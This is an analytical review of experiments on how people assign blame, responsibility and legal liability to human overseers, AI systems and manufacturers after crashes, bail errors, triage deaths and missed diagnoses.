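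A fourth group, of 35 people, read one report each and answered questions about fault, blame, cause and legal liability, among others. The seven averages that compared the driver with the AI side lay between 22.8 and 29.1. Avery found no reliable difference among them, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest one. The participants also rated each party's conduct separately, on scales where 50 meant "unsure". Their average was 42 for whether the driver had behaved morally wrongly and 52 for whether the driver had violated norms. So they blamed the driver more than the AI side without being sure that the driver had done anything wrong. On a scale that compares two parties, people can assign one of them the larger share of the fault even if they think there is little fault to share.

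### A judge who followed bad advice

Avery's second set of experiments concerned a bail decision. A court uses an AI with an excellent record to recommend bail. A judge must review each case and is "ultimately responsible" for the outcome, but almost always follows the recommendation. When a 26-year-old Black man is charged with assault and battery, the AI recommends $40,000 instead of the more usual $5,000, and the judge agrees. The man can't pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dropped. Auditors later conclude that racial bias may have influenced the decision.

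Half of the 130 participants read this story, and half read one in which a trained human expert made the recommendation. They rated fault on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), and the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert. The average for the human expert did not differ reliably from 50, so people divided the fault about evenly between two humans but put more of it on the judge when the adviser was a machine. The judge had the same duty and opportunity to review the case in both versions, so a difference in the judge's capacity can't easily explain the result.

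Avery favours moral capacity, the ability to make moral decisions, as the explanation. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18. People may find it hard to blame something they don't regard as a moral actor, and so blame the nearest person instead. Avery contrasts this with Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system. The participants were members of the public reading a short story, with no obvious interest in protecting a bail algorithm.

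Across the three actors, those rated higher in moral capacity received more fault, but the link was weak. The article reports a *t* value of 5.48 with a *p* value of .02, which is inconsistent. If 5.48 is an *F* value, which would match that *p* value, moral capacity accounts for about 2% of the variation in fault. In the car experiments, participants faulted developers no more than the AI, even though developers are people and presumably have moral capacity. Avery replies that developers did their work long before the crash and are too scattered to look like a single moral actor. That may be right, but it would mean that distance from the harm explains much of how participants assigned fault.

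In the final experiment, 80 people read the story with the AI adviser, and half of them also read a passage about research on handovers. Fault averaged 38.3 without the passage and 49.4, about an even split, with it. Some participants may simply have given the answer that the passage pointed to, because it said that system design "sets the human up for failure", that hardly any judge could have caught the mistake, and that this judge had no way to discover whether the AI was right. Answers also varied more among those who read it, and Avery suspects that it led some people to fault the judge more. Even after reading that the judge could not have known, participants on average assigned the judge about half of the fault.

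### Blame for the crash or for the lapse before it

One reading of these results is that people hold a driver responsible even when they can see that the driver was unable to act, which would be a plain error on most accounts of blame. Another is that they blame Robyn for reading the news when Robyn could have been watching the road. On that reading, Robyn broke a duty to monitor, and being unable to react afterwards is no defence, just as slow reflexes don't excuse a drunk driver.

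The study by Beckers and colleagues can't settle this, because every version of Robyn gave participants some ground for blame. They rated the attentive Robyn well able to take over, at about 75, so they could blame Robyn for not doing it. They thought the distracted Robyn was much less able, but they could blame that Robyn for not watching. Nobody read about a driver who had stayed alert and still had no chance. The near-zero link between ability and responsibility has the same weakness, because it is a single estimate for all five stories, and four of them involve a distracted driver. If people blame distracted drivers for the distraction, ability at the last moment shouldn't matter in those four stories, even if it matters a lot for an attentive driver. Estimating the link separately for the attentive group would be an easy first check, though an imprecise one with only about fifty people.

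Most of the reasons that participants gave concern supervision, which favours the second reading. So does the direct effect of distraction, which raised responsibility while it lowered ability. In *Mental control and attributions of blame for negligent wrongdoing*, Murray, Krasich and colleagues tested whether people are as strict about a lapse that someone can't easily help, using stories that didn't involve automation. In one, a man called Randy has promised to buy ingredients for a birthday cake but drives straight past the shop. Blame averaged 5.66 out of 7 when his mind was wandering idly and he could easily have refocused, and 4.45 when he was fixed on his worries and couldn't easily have done so. In a second story, about a forgotten travel form, the averages were 6.00 and 5.21.

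People therefore do consider capacity when they judge a lapse of attention, specifically the capacity to control the lapse. This also helps to explain why it made no difference whether Robyn chose to be distracted. Robyn's thoughts of dinner and holidays resemble Randy's idle mind-wandering, which people think he could have stopped. Beckers and colleagues correctly treated Robyn's mind-wandering as unintentional, but they never described it as uncontrollable.

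Murray and colleagues also found that people judge others partly by their own experience. Participants who first described three occasions when they had failed to pay attention blamed Randy less than those who described trips to the grocery store (4.78 versus 5.41). The effect disappeared when the researchers averaged blame with fault, guilt and moral responsibility, so it is fragile. If it is real, it may bear on Robyn's case, because 201 of Beckers and colleagues' 250 participants never or rarely drove a partially automated car. Few can have known how hard it is to keep watching one that drives well.

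Other evidence fits the first reading better. In *Attention all 'drivers'*, Wotton, Bennett and colleagues (2022) gave 205 people stories in which a car hits a pedestrian while the driver is on the phone, asleep, working or under the influence. What the driver was doing made no significant difference to blame. If people were judging the earlier lapse, they should have blamed a driver under the influence more than one who was working. But a sleeping driver is also less able to respond than one on the phone, and that made no significant difference either. Perhaps people treat all four cases as the same offence, failing to pay proper attention. Blame for the driver fell as the level of automation rose, but it never disappeared.

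*Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010) provides the most direct evidence that people neglect capacity. Only ratings of how far a person had caused the harm predicted blame; ratings of controllability and foreseeability did not. Participants also blamed an innocent person less because of the negligent person's causal contribution, but they never used the innocent person's contribution to reduce blame on the negligent one. A distracted driver and a car that signalled for help would fit that pattern if people see the car as the innocent party. But the study covered a single case of negligence, and its results conflict with Franklin and colleagues' finding that people assign less blame for mistakes in difficult situations, and with the effect of time in Avery's own reports.

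The evidence favours the second reading, at least for distracted drivers. People partly excuse a lack of time or a hard situation, but they are much less willing to excuse an inability that seems to be the driver's own doing, which is how they see inattention and rusty skills. This makes their judgments more consistent, but not necessarily fair. Avery cites a review which found that automation complacency, the tendency to monitor less closely when a machine is doing the work, affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor explicit instructions prevent it. If so, people who blame the lapse are right to consider what the driver was able to do, but they overestimate how long anyone can watch a machine that hardly ever fails.

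### What a decisive experiment would vary

An experiment to separate these readings would have to vary the driver's attention and the time available independently, and state plainly what an alert driver could have done in that time. Beckers and colleagues left out the crucial case, in which Robyn has watched the road throughout but gets only half a second's warning, too little for anyone to react. If people ignored capacity, they would blame Robyn about as much as an alert driver who had ten seconds and did nothing, but if they were blaming earlier lapses, they would blame Robyn very little.

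A case in which Robyn is distracted but has the same half-second to react would instead test why people blame her for inattention. Watching the road would not have helped her prevent the crash. Learning this should lead people to blame her less if they blame her only for causing the crash through inattention, but not if they object to the inattention itself.

The experiment should also vary the duty to monitor. In one version, the manual would require Robyn to watch the road. In another, it would allow reading until the car signals Robyn to take over. Participants would answer separately whether Robyn should have been watching, whether Robyn should have taken over, and how much blame Robyn deserves. In a last version, the driver would try to stay alert but drift off after three uneventful hours, a lapse that is hard to avoid. This driver most resembles a real overseer, and existing studies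 provide little evidence of how people would judge such a case.

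## Having the power to step in: manual overrides, hospital triage and drone control

An onlooker can always point out that a driver who got half a second's warning still had a steering wheel and might have used it. In the two-driver experiments, participants rated Hank far more harshly when he had a working override than when he did not, but his duty differed between those conditions as well as his power to act. Other researchers have varied the human's power to act in surgery, hospital triage and drone control as well as in cars. One pair of studies instead varied the driver's duty to watch while keeping the driver in the same seat.

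### A manual mode that stays off

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, studied autonomous machines that let people take control. According to the physician Dinerstein's summary in *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 97 Americans in the first experiment chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual override and cost 10% more. Most wanted the override, even though the car drove better without human control.

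In the next experiment, 136 Norwegians read about a crash in 2035 involving a privately owned, fully autonomous car that is safer than human drivers. The car swerves into traffic by mistake and hits another car, and both drivers are badly hurt. The car has no manual mode in one version, while in the other it has one but the owner has chosen the autonomous mode. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, how angry they felt, and how liable the owner and the manufacturer were for the victims' losses. These ratings measure blame and lay views of liability, but not judgments of duty.

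Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They considered the manufacturer less liable in that case, though still more liable than the owner. People who owned cars with some self-driving ability showed the same pattern, so inexperience with such cars doesn't explain it.

In the late-handover study by Beckers and colleagues, by contrast, participants held the driver far more responsible than the manufacturer. This may be because the driver, Robyn, failed to respond to a request to take over, while the car in the Norwegian study makes its mistake without requesting help. In that situation, a manual mode adds to the owner's blame but doesn't make the owner the main culprit.

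Arnestad and colleagues found the same effect outside driving. In one story, a surgical robot mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour and the patient dies. In another, an AI radiologist mistakes an early cancer for healthy tissue. In a third, a financial planner takes over a widow's account and leaves it to a stock-picking robot, which puts all her money into a company that goes bankrupt hours later. Participants again blamed the human more if the system had a manual mode, and held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human. The planner has a professional duty to look after the widow's money whether or not the robot has a manual mode, so it is less likely that a manual mode raises blame only by suggesting a duty readers would otherwise have missed.

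### Why an unused option attracts blame

Arnestad and colleagues say that the effect occurs even when people lack the time or ability to take control. The crash story supports this only indirectly, because readers had to infer that the sudden swerve left hardly any time to intervene. The owner also had plenty of time before the swerve to choose the manual mode, so readers who blamed the owner may have been thinking of that earlier choice rather than a missed intervention.

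In the last experiment, 454 American participants read about an autonomous car that injures a child. The stories differed in whether the car had a manual mode and whether the AI was as likely to err as a human or less likely. The researchers measured two possible links between manual mode and blame: perceived causation, the belief that the person helped to cause the accident, and counterfactual cognition, the thought that things would have gone differently if the person had acted differently. The manual mode increased both, and both were associated with more blame. Participants still blamed the person when the AI was less likely to err than a human.

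The researchers measured these two beliefs but did not manipulate them, so the beliefs may partly result from blame, as Alicke's account predicts.

The thought "if only he had driven himself" can also be true without showing that the owner did anything wrong. Suppose the autonomous mode crashes on one trip in a million and a human driver on two. Choosing the autonomous mode halves the risk. But once that mode has crashed, the owner would almost certainly have been fine driving by hand, because a human driver completes 999,998 of a million trips safely (assuming that the two kinds of crash have unrelated causes). The observer knows that this trip went wrong, but the owner had to choose beforehand, when the autonomous mode was the safer option, as it still is for the next trip.

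Arnestad and colleagues connect their results to *actio libera in causa*, a legal principle that holds people accountable for an offence, such as drunk driving, if they willingly put themselves in the situation that led to it. The principle is a weak justification for blaming the owner, though, because getting drunk makes a crash more likely, while choosing the safer driving mode makes one less likely.

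An older result fits the idea that being able to override a car removes an excuse. McManus and Rutchick used stories in which a crash was certain to kill either the driver or two construction workers. According to Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021) in *Plenty of blame to go around*, participants blamed the owner of a self-driving car less than an ordinary driver if the car was in full control. If the owner could have overridden the car but didn't, participants blamed the owner no less than an ordinary driver. They blamed an owner who did override it even more, which agrees with the harsh ratings for bad interventions in the two-driver experiments.

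### A nurse in, on or out of the loop

Organisations can give a person power over a system by providing an override, requiring the person's approval for every decision, or having the person stand by. *In the loop, out of sync*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, reports two experiments on this choice. In the stories, an AI triage system called Astra gives a patient too low a priority and the patient dies, although proper care would have prevented the death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operates it, the hospital IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

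In the first experiment, each of the 260 participants read one of three versions, with the nurse in, on or out of the loop. Ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two versions and much lower in the third. According to the abstract, the gap between the averages was more than 1.39 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for a nurse in the loop was higher than about 92% of the ratings for a nurse out of the loop.

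People did not judge acts more harshly than omissions here, since they held the nurse who approved a wrong classification no more responsible than the one who let it stand. This suggests that Haidt and Baron's finding about responsible roles also holds for an overseer who fails to notice an error.

A nurse who must approve each triage classification at least has a reason to look at it, but a nurse who only monitors the system and can override it can easily miss one, because patients keep moving through whether or not anyone looks. If people hold both nurses equally responsible, a hospital that moves a nurse from approving to monitoring makes errors less likely to be caught, while the public still expects the nurse to catch them.

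The three versions also can't separate the effect of having the power to intervene from the effect of having a duty to. A nurse out of the loop can't correct Astra, so nobody would expect the nurse to, and the gap of 1.39 standard deviations measures both effects combined.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, again varied the nurse's position and also varied the system's design. It used two requirements that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. A system must *track* the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive. Astra would fail this if, say, it ranked patients by how quickly staff could discharge them. The system's behaviour must also be *traceable* to at least one person who understands what it can do, where it fails and its likely effects.

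When the system didn't meet these requirements, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they didn't hold the nurse any less responsible. With about 260 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so any reduction in the nurse's perceived responsibility was probably small. The effects on the IT staff and the board weren't large either. Based on the published figures, they were about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, well below the effect of taking the nurse out of the loop.

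According to the abstract, design failures shift blame up the chain of command, but in the ratings people assigned more responsibility at the top and the same amount at the bottom. The nurse may have known equally little about the system in both versions, since tracing requires only one person who understands it, and that person may work in IT. If so, readers had no reason to change the nurse's rating. Otherwise, the unchanged rating could mean that they neglected the nurse's capacity to catch errors, which is harder when nobody understands the system.

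### The same seat with and without a duty to watch

Copp and colleagues came closer to testing duty by itself. Their story, based on the 2018 Uber crash, is about Kate, a professional test driver with 10,000 miles of experience in self-driving cars. Kate is looking at her phone when the car hits and kills a pedestrian crossing the street illegally. In one version, the company has said that the car needs a driver who pays attention and can intervene at all times. In another, it has said that the car doesn't need consistent oversight. A third version doesn't mention oversight, and in a fourth the self-driving mode is off. The 310 participants in the first study and 260 in the second rated Kate's and the company's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

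| Version of the story | Kate, Study 1 | Kate, Study 2 | Company, Study 1 | Company, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight required | 74.2 | 60.3 | 51.6 | 59.3 |
| Oversight not required | 61.3 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 56.6 |
| Oversight not mentioned | 62.7 | 63.6 | 59.9 | 58.1 |
| Self-driving mode off | 74.2 | 65.5 | 39.5 | 34.1 |

A stated duty to watch raised participants' ratings of Kate's responsibility by 13 points in the first study and by about 10 in the second. Her conduct and her place in the car were the same with or without the duty, which is good evidence that people respond to the duty itself. Its effect on whether participants thought she should face criminal responsibility is less certain. The share in favour rose from 45% to 56% in the first study and from 49% to 58% in the second, but neither study established that difference reliably.

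Kate's ratings remained at 61 and 50 when the company had told her that nobody needed to watch. People may have thought that a paid test driver should watch the road whatever the company says. They may also have doubted the company's statement because they had just read that the car killed someone. Either way, people seem to infer a duty from more than an employer's written policy.

When the story didn't mention oversight, participants in the first study rated Kate as if she had no duty to watch, but those in the second rated her as if she had one. In experiments that leave the duty unstated, as the stories about Hank did, ratings may therefore depend on what a particular group of participants assumes.

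The studies also differ on whether the driver's duty to watch reduces the company's responsibility. In the first, participants rated the company about 13 points less responsible when it required Kate to watch, but in the second they rated it slightly more responsible. Copp and colleagues had changed several details between the studies, including where the sliders started, and couldn't determine which result was more reliable. They conclude that companies don't escape responsibility by requiring oversight. The first study's result is consistent with Arnestad and colleagues' finding that a manual mode makes the manufacturer seem less liable.

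### Choosing among actions that can't work

In all of these experiments, outsiders judged a fictional overseer. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) instead put 274 people in the overseer's role and asked how responsible they felt. The participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying by itself, with readings such as wind speed, battery level and distance to the nearest obstacle. Near the end of each video, a sound signalled a critical situation and the interface highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six possible actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing at once. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one.

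A simulated AI let one group choose from all six actions and limited the other groups to four, two or one by greying out the rest. In each of the first nine rounds, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI always left it selectable. Participants with only one available action could therefore hardly fail, and many of them would have finished the experiment without a crash to feel responsible for. So the researchers made every action in the tenth round lead to a crash, even those that looked sensible.

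Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those with one selectable action agreed less than the other three groups, and the groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ reliably. None of the groups had any real power over the last crash, but they differed in how much power they seemed to have. A person with two actions to choose from, unlike a person with only one, could suspect that the other action would have worked.

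This is similar to the effect of an unused manual mode, except that here people were judging themselves. Participants with a single action also gave lower ratings when asked whether they had caused the crash, could have avoided it and could have foreseen it. A second option that does nothing might therefore be enough to make overseers feel responsible, which is why token choices in oversight jobs are a concern.

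The difference could also come from what participants learned in earlier rounds. By the tenth round, participants with one action had seen it succeed nine times, so they had good reason to suspect the system when the action failed. Those with more actions had made more mistakes, and feedback after each round explained why a drone had crashed, so they had learned that crashes tend to follow wrong choices. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have rigged the first round for some participants, before anyone had a record of success or failure.

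Participants' other answers also suggest that experience matters. After the first round, those with one action didn't feel reliably less autonomous than the others, but the gap was wider in later rounds. Someone who reads a single paragraph about a nurse or a driver doesn't have that experience, and may underestimate how little choice an overseer feels after many rounds of confirming a machine's decisions.

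The drone overseers judged themselves less responsible when they lacked options, whereas readers of the late-handover stories hardly excused Robyn for being less able to take control. People may be more lenient with themselves. The difference could also be that the AI had taken away the drone overseers' options, while Robyn's inability looked like her own doing.

### When people blame the robot

A study by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan seems to contradict the evidence that people blame monitors. *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, a 2019 NC State press release about the study, reports that participants usually blamed the human for a workplace accident if the human was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it.

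The study's abstract, reprinted in the same release, gives a milder result. People blamed humans most overall, followed by robots and then environmental factors. They blamed non-autonomous robots almost as little as the environment, and autonomous robots almost as much as the human. The abstract is the better guide because the researchers wrote it to report their results. It shows that people blame a robot more if it is autonomous, but not that they excuse the human.

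The human's role in the stories also differs from that of an overseer. Wells reports in *Humans don't love work robots, and that could create a productivity paradox* that the 164 participants read 18 stories set in healthcare, the military and industry, and reprints one. An autonomous warehouse robot brings the wrong parts to an inspection station. An employee notices, works out that the robot was wrongly stocked earlier that day and fetches the right parts by hand, but the shipment is late. The employee catches and corrects the error, so there is no missed intervention to blame anyone for. If people blame whoever broke a norm, as Meier and colleagues found, the employee should receive little blame, and a late shipment is also a much smaller harm than a patient's death.

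The response format may also matter. Furlough and colleagues had participants allocate blame among the human, the robot and the environment. If people divide a fixed amount, any blame they add to the robot must be taken from the human or the environment. A division of 80 to 20 between human and robot might become 50 to 50 when the robot is autonomous. With separate scales, as in the triage experiments, the human could stay at 70 while the robot rose from 20 to 70. Only the first result makes it look as if people blame the human less, although participants in both cases might just think that the robot deserves more blame.

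*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) found evidence for the second pattern. Its three experiments compared autonomous robots with ordinary machines, and more sophisticated robots with less sophisticated ones. People blamed the more autonomous machines more for the harm, but they blamed the humans responsible for safe operation about the same either way.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) found that supervision did affect participants' judgements. The main sample of 3,315 US residents read about an offence committed in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The story described the offender as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Participants then rated the responsibility, awareness and deserved punishment of the offender and of others who might be liable, such as the manufacturer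 and the supervisor.

Participants considered the supervisor more responsible and more deserving of punishment when the AI or robot was supervised than when it was autonomous. Supervision had the opposite effect on ratings of the other parties connected with the machine. Lima and colleagues obtained similar results from a demographically representative sample of 244 people. Participants also rated the machine itself as slightly less responsible when it was supervised, but supervision accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the ratings.

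The results of Lima and colleagues and of Dawtry and Callan can both be right, because the two teams changed different things. Lima and colleagues changed whether a human was supervising, while Dawtry and Callan changed the machine and kept a human responsible for its safety. Making the machine more independent doesn't seem to reduce the blame on a person whose job is to answer for it, whereas taking that job away does. Lima and colleagues' participants also thought the supervisor was more aware of what the system was doing when it was supervised. They may have assumed that supervisors know what the machine is doing, even though an overseer who misses an error is unaware of what it just did.

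## Radiologists and AI readings: when a warning creates a duty

An overseer who misses an error can often say that nothing drew their attention to it, but not if they received a warning. Radiologists who work with AI now get many warnings. The software marks a scan as normal or abnormal, and the radiologist makes the final decision to accept or reject that result. If the software marks a scan with a tumour as normal and the radiologist also misses the tumour, the error is a missed intervention. It is a bad intervention if the radiologist dismisses a correct flag. The radiologist makes the same mistake about the same scan in both cases, so researchers can vary the AI's result while keeping the radiologist's conduct constant.

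### Five versions of a missed diagnosis

The psychologist Michael Bernstein, the radiology researcher Grayson Baird and colleagues ran a mock-jury study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about a missed lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case and then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, so the study measured lay judgments of liability. It comes closer to measuring judgments of duty than most of this research, but the question presupposed a duty, so participants judged only whether the radiologist had fulfilled it.

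| Version of the story | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and half of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |

A correct AI warning raised the share of participants who found against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer. One likely reason is that the flag shows the abnormality was visible. Even without AI, a miss is hard to defend. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once lay jurors can see an abnormality that someone has pointed out, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. Their reaction is partly hindsight, but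 the software flagged the bleed before anyone knew how the case would end, so its flag is better evidence that the radiologist could have seen it.

The flag also gives the radiologist a reason to take special care, just as Malle and colleagues say that knowing about a risk can create an obligation. The experiment can't separate this effect from the flag's effect as evidence that the bleed was visible. A new version would separate them if the software found the bleed but showed its result only after the radiologist had signed the report. The bleed would be just as visible, but the radiologist would have had no warning.

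The radiologist's defense was only slightly stronger when the AI also missed the abnormality. The share of participants siding with the plaintiff was 6 percentage points lower than without AI for the bleed and 2 points lower for the cancer, and neither difference was statistically reliable. In the two-driver experiments, a machine making the same mistake also did little to reduce the blame on the human overseer.

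Participants sided with the plaintiff more often after a wrong override than after a missed one, by 23 points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern with cars, but some of their participants may have suspected that the overseer meant to kill, whereas the radiologist believes the scan is clear. People therefore seem to judge a wrong override more harshly than a missed one even when it is an honest mistake.

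### What the error rates tell a jury

Two versions of each story stated how often the AI is wrong. The researchers set the *false discovery rate*, the share of the AI's flags that are false alarms, at 50%, and the *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clears that miss an abnormality, at 1%. For the brain bleed, stating the relevant rate lowered the share siding with the plaintiff by 24 percentage points when the AI had found the bleed and by 16 when it had missed it. For the lung cancer, the reductions were only 6 and 7 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each version. The evidence that stating error rates softens judgments is therefore good for the brain bleed but weak for the lung cancer.

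In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the 50% false discovery rate well but the 1% false omission rate less well, because a tool whose all-clears are right 99 times in 100 sounds excellent. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such a reliable tool missed the bleed, the bleed must have been very hard to see. The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about a less reliable tool. Disclosing a false omission rate of 20% should help the radiologist more than disclosing 1% if people respond to the reminder that AI makes mistakes, but less if they use the rate to judge how hard the scan was to read.

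### How often a flag is right

The error rate that a lawyer chooses to state can make the same tool sound reliable or useless. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, cite a review in which AI systems for chest X-rays had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.89. They catch 87% of the abnormal X-rays, and they wrongly flag 11% of the normal ones. The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common the disease is:

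chance that a flag is right = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ (sensitivity × frequency + false-alarm rate × (1 − frequency))

Suppose 1% of patients have lung cancer. Of 10,000 X-rays, 100 show cancer, and the software flags 87 of them. It also flags 1,089 (11%) of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 87 of the 1,176 flags, or 7.4%, are right. About 93% are wrong, but a juror who hears of an "11% false-alarm rate" might think only 11% are. If 10% of patients had cancer, 47% of the same software's flags would be right, close to the figure in the mock trials.

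A flag that is usually wrong can still deserve attention. This one raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 7.4%. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as ordering a needless CT scan, a scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%, so the flag alone would justify one. But the radiologist also looks at the X-ray. If radiologists miss a fifth of cancers and correctly clear nine-tenths of healthy patients, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, they would see nothing in 17 of the 87 flagged cancers and in 980 of the 1,089 false alarms. When a radiologist has looked carefully at a flagged X-ray and found nothing, the chance of cancer is therefore 17 in 997, or 1.7%, and overruling the software is reasonable. In practice, the software and the radiologist probably tend to miss the same faint tumours. The cancers the software flags would then be easier to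 see, so the radiologist would miss fewer of them and the remaining risk would be even lower.

For the brain bleed, however, if half of the flags are right, the same assumptions leave an 18% chance of a bleed after the radiologist has looked and seen nothing. According to the 2026 follow-up, the patient in the team's bleed story then receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes a bleed worse. Delaying the drug can also harm a stroke patient, but with an 18% risk a careful radiologist would at least ask a colleague to look before clearing the scan.

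If participants had assumed that the AI was nearly always correct, they were therefore right to soften their judgment, but perhaps not by as much as they did. A radiologist who gets a warning with an even chance of being right has more reason for care than one who gets no warning, so the share of participants siding with the plaintiff should fall between the figures for no AI and for an AI with no stated error rate. It did for the cancer. For the bleed it was 48.8%, lower than the 56.3% without AI, though that difference wasn't reliable.

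### Looking twice

The follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist worked. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed. The radiologist looked at the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result (single-read), or twice, once before seeing the result and once after (double-read). In every version, the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist found no bleed on any reading, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

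Participants sided with the plaintiff less often when there were two readings (74 of 140, or 52.9%) than when there was one (106 of 142, or 74.7%). This 22-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 points. The second reading seems to have removed the penalty for contradicting a correct AI, since 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the plaintiff in the earlier study when there was no AI.

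The legal standard helps explain why looking twice might count as meeting the duty. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants first read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. This standard applies to how radiologists do their work, not to whether they reach the right answer. A radiologist who goes back to the scan after the flag has responded to the warning, even if the answer stays the same. Someone who looks only once may have been just as careful, but nothing they do in the story shows it. Missing the bleed twice could also suggest that it was hard to see. Participants could equally have taken it as a sign of incompetence, but on balance they didn't.

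Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, suggests that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding. This can't be right as it stands, because the radiologist who read the scan only once rejected the AI's finding. More plausibly, jurors valued the independent judgment in a first reading made before the AI could influence it.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study didn't explore the reasons for the effect. The design also changed two things at once, the number of readings and whether one of them came before the AI's result. A third version, with two readings after the flag, would show which change matters. If only the number of readings matters, a hospital could ask for a second reading of just the flagged scans, which would take far less time than reading every scan twice.

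### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

AI can also advise on treatment, where the doctor chooses between options instead of spotting something in an image. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults and analysed answers from 1,356. In their scenario, an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher score means less liability.

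| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI's advice raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. The AI's advice therefore affected scores almost twice as much as medical custom did. In this experiment, a doctor who received unusual advice scored slightly better by following it (5.09) than by rejecting it in favour of standard care (4.55), although legal scholars had warned that following such advice would expose doctors to lawsuits.

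Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and found the same order of ratings. They take this as evidence that the pattern has lasted, but it was much weaker. The AI's support added only 0.42 points to the rating, and the standard dose added 0.29. Ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice no longer differed reliably. The new question was worded differently and placed participants in a lawsuit scenario, so the weaker pattern doesn't necessarily mean that Americans have become less impressed by AI.

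They also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose (5.31, compared with 6.03 for the doctor who accepted it). A naive belief that machines are infallible is therefore unlikely to be the only reason people penalise doctors for rejecting AI advice.

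Tobia and colleagues had no condition without AI, so their ratings can't show whether people judge a doctor more leniently for accepting AI advice or more harshly for rejecting it. The radiology experiments did include that condition. Compared with radiologists who had no AI, people judged those who contradicted a correct AI clearly more harshly, but didn't reliably judge those who made the same mistake as the AI more leniently. If treatment decisions work the same way, most of the 1.22-point difference is a penalty for going against the AI. They may work differently, because a doctor who follows a recommendation has acted on advice, whereas a radiologist who accepts a mistaken all-clear has still failed to read the scan correctly.

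### A driver who obeyed the warning

An AI warning had the opposite effect in an experiment in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023). In one version of the scenario, a driver called Alex approaches a stop sign in fog, and an AI assistant warns him of the danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. He brakes but still hits a car that has priority. In another version, a wiring fault has disabled the assistant, and Alex brakes on instinct and crashes in the same way. On a 200-point scale, participants rated Alex 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active, and the assistant 47 points more responsible, even though they described it as a tool.

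A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with bright fog lights. Longin and colleagues conclude that only an AI shares responsibility with its user. The device ratings support this, since people rated working fog lights 14 points less responsible than broken ones. The evidence about the driver is weaker. Alex's responsibility also fell by 17 points when the fog lights worked. That fall wasn't reliable in the main statistical test, but the difference between 17 and 28 points is too small to detect with these samples.

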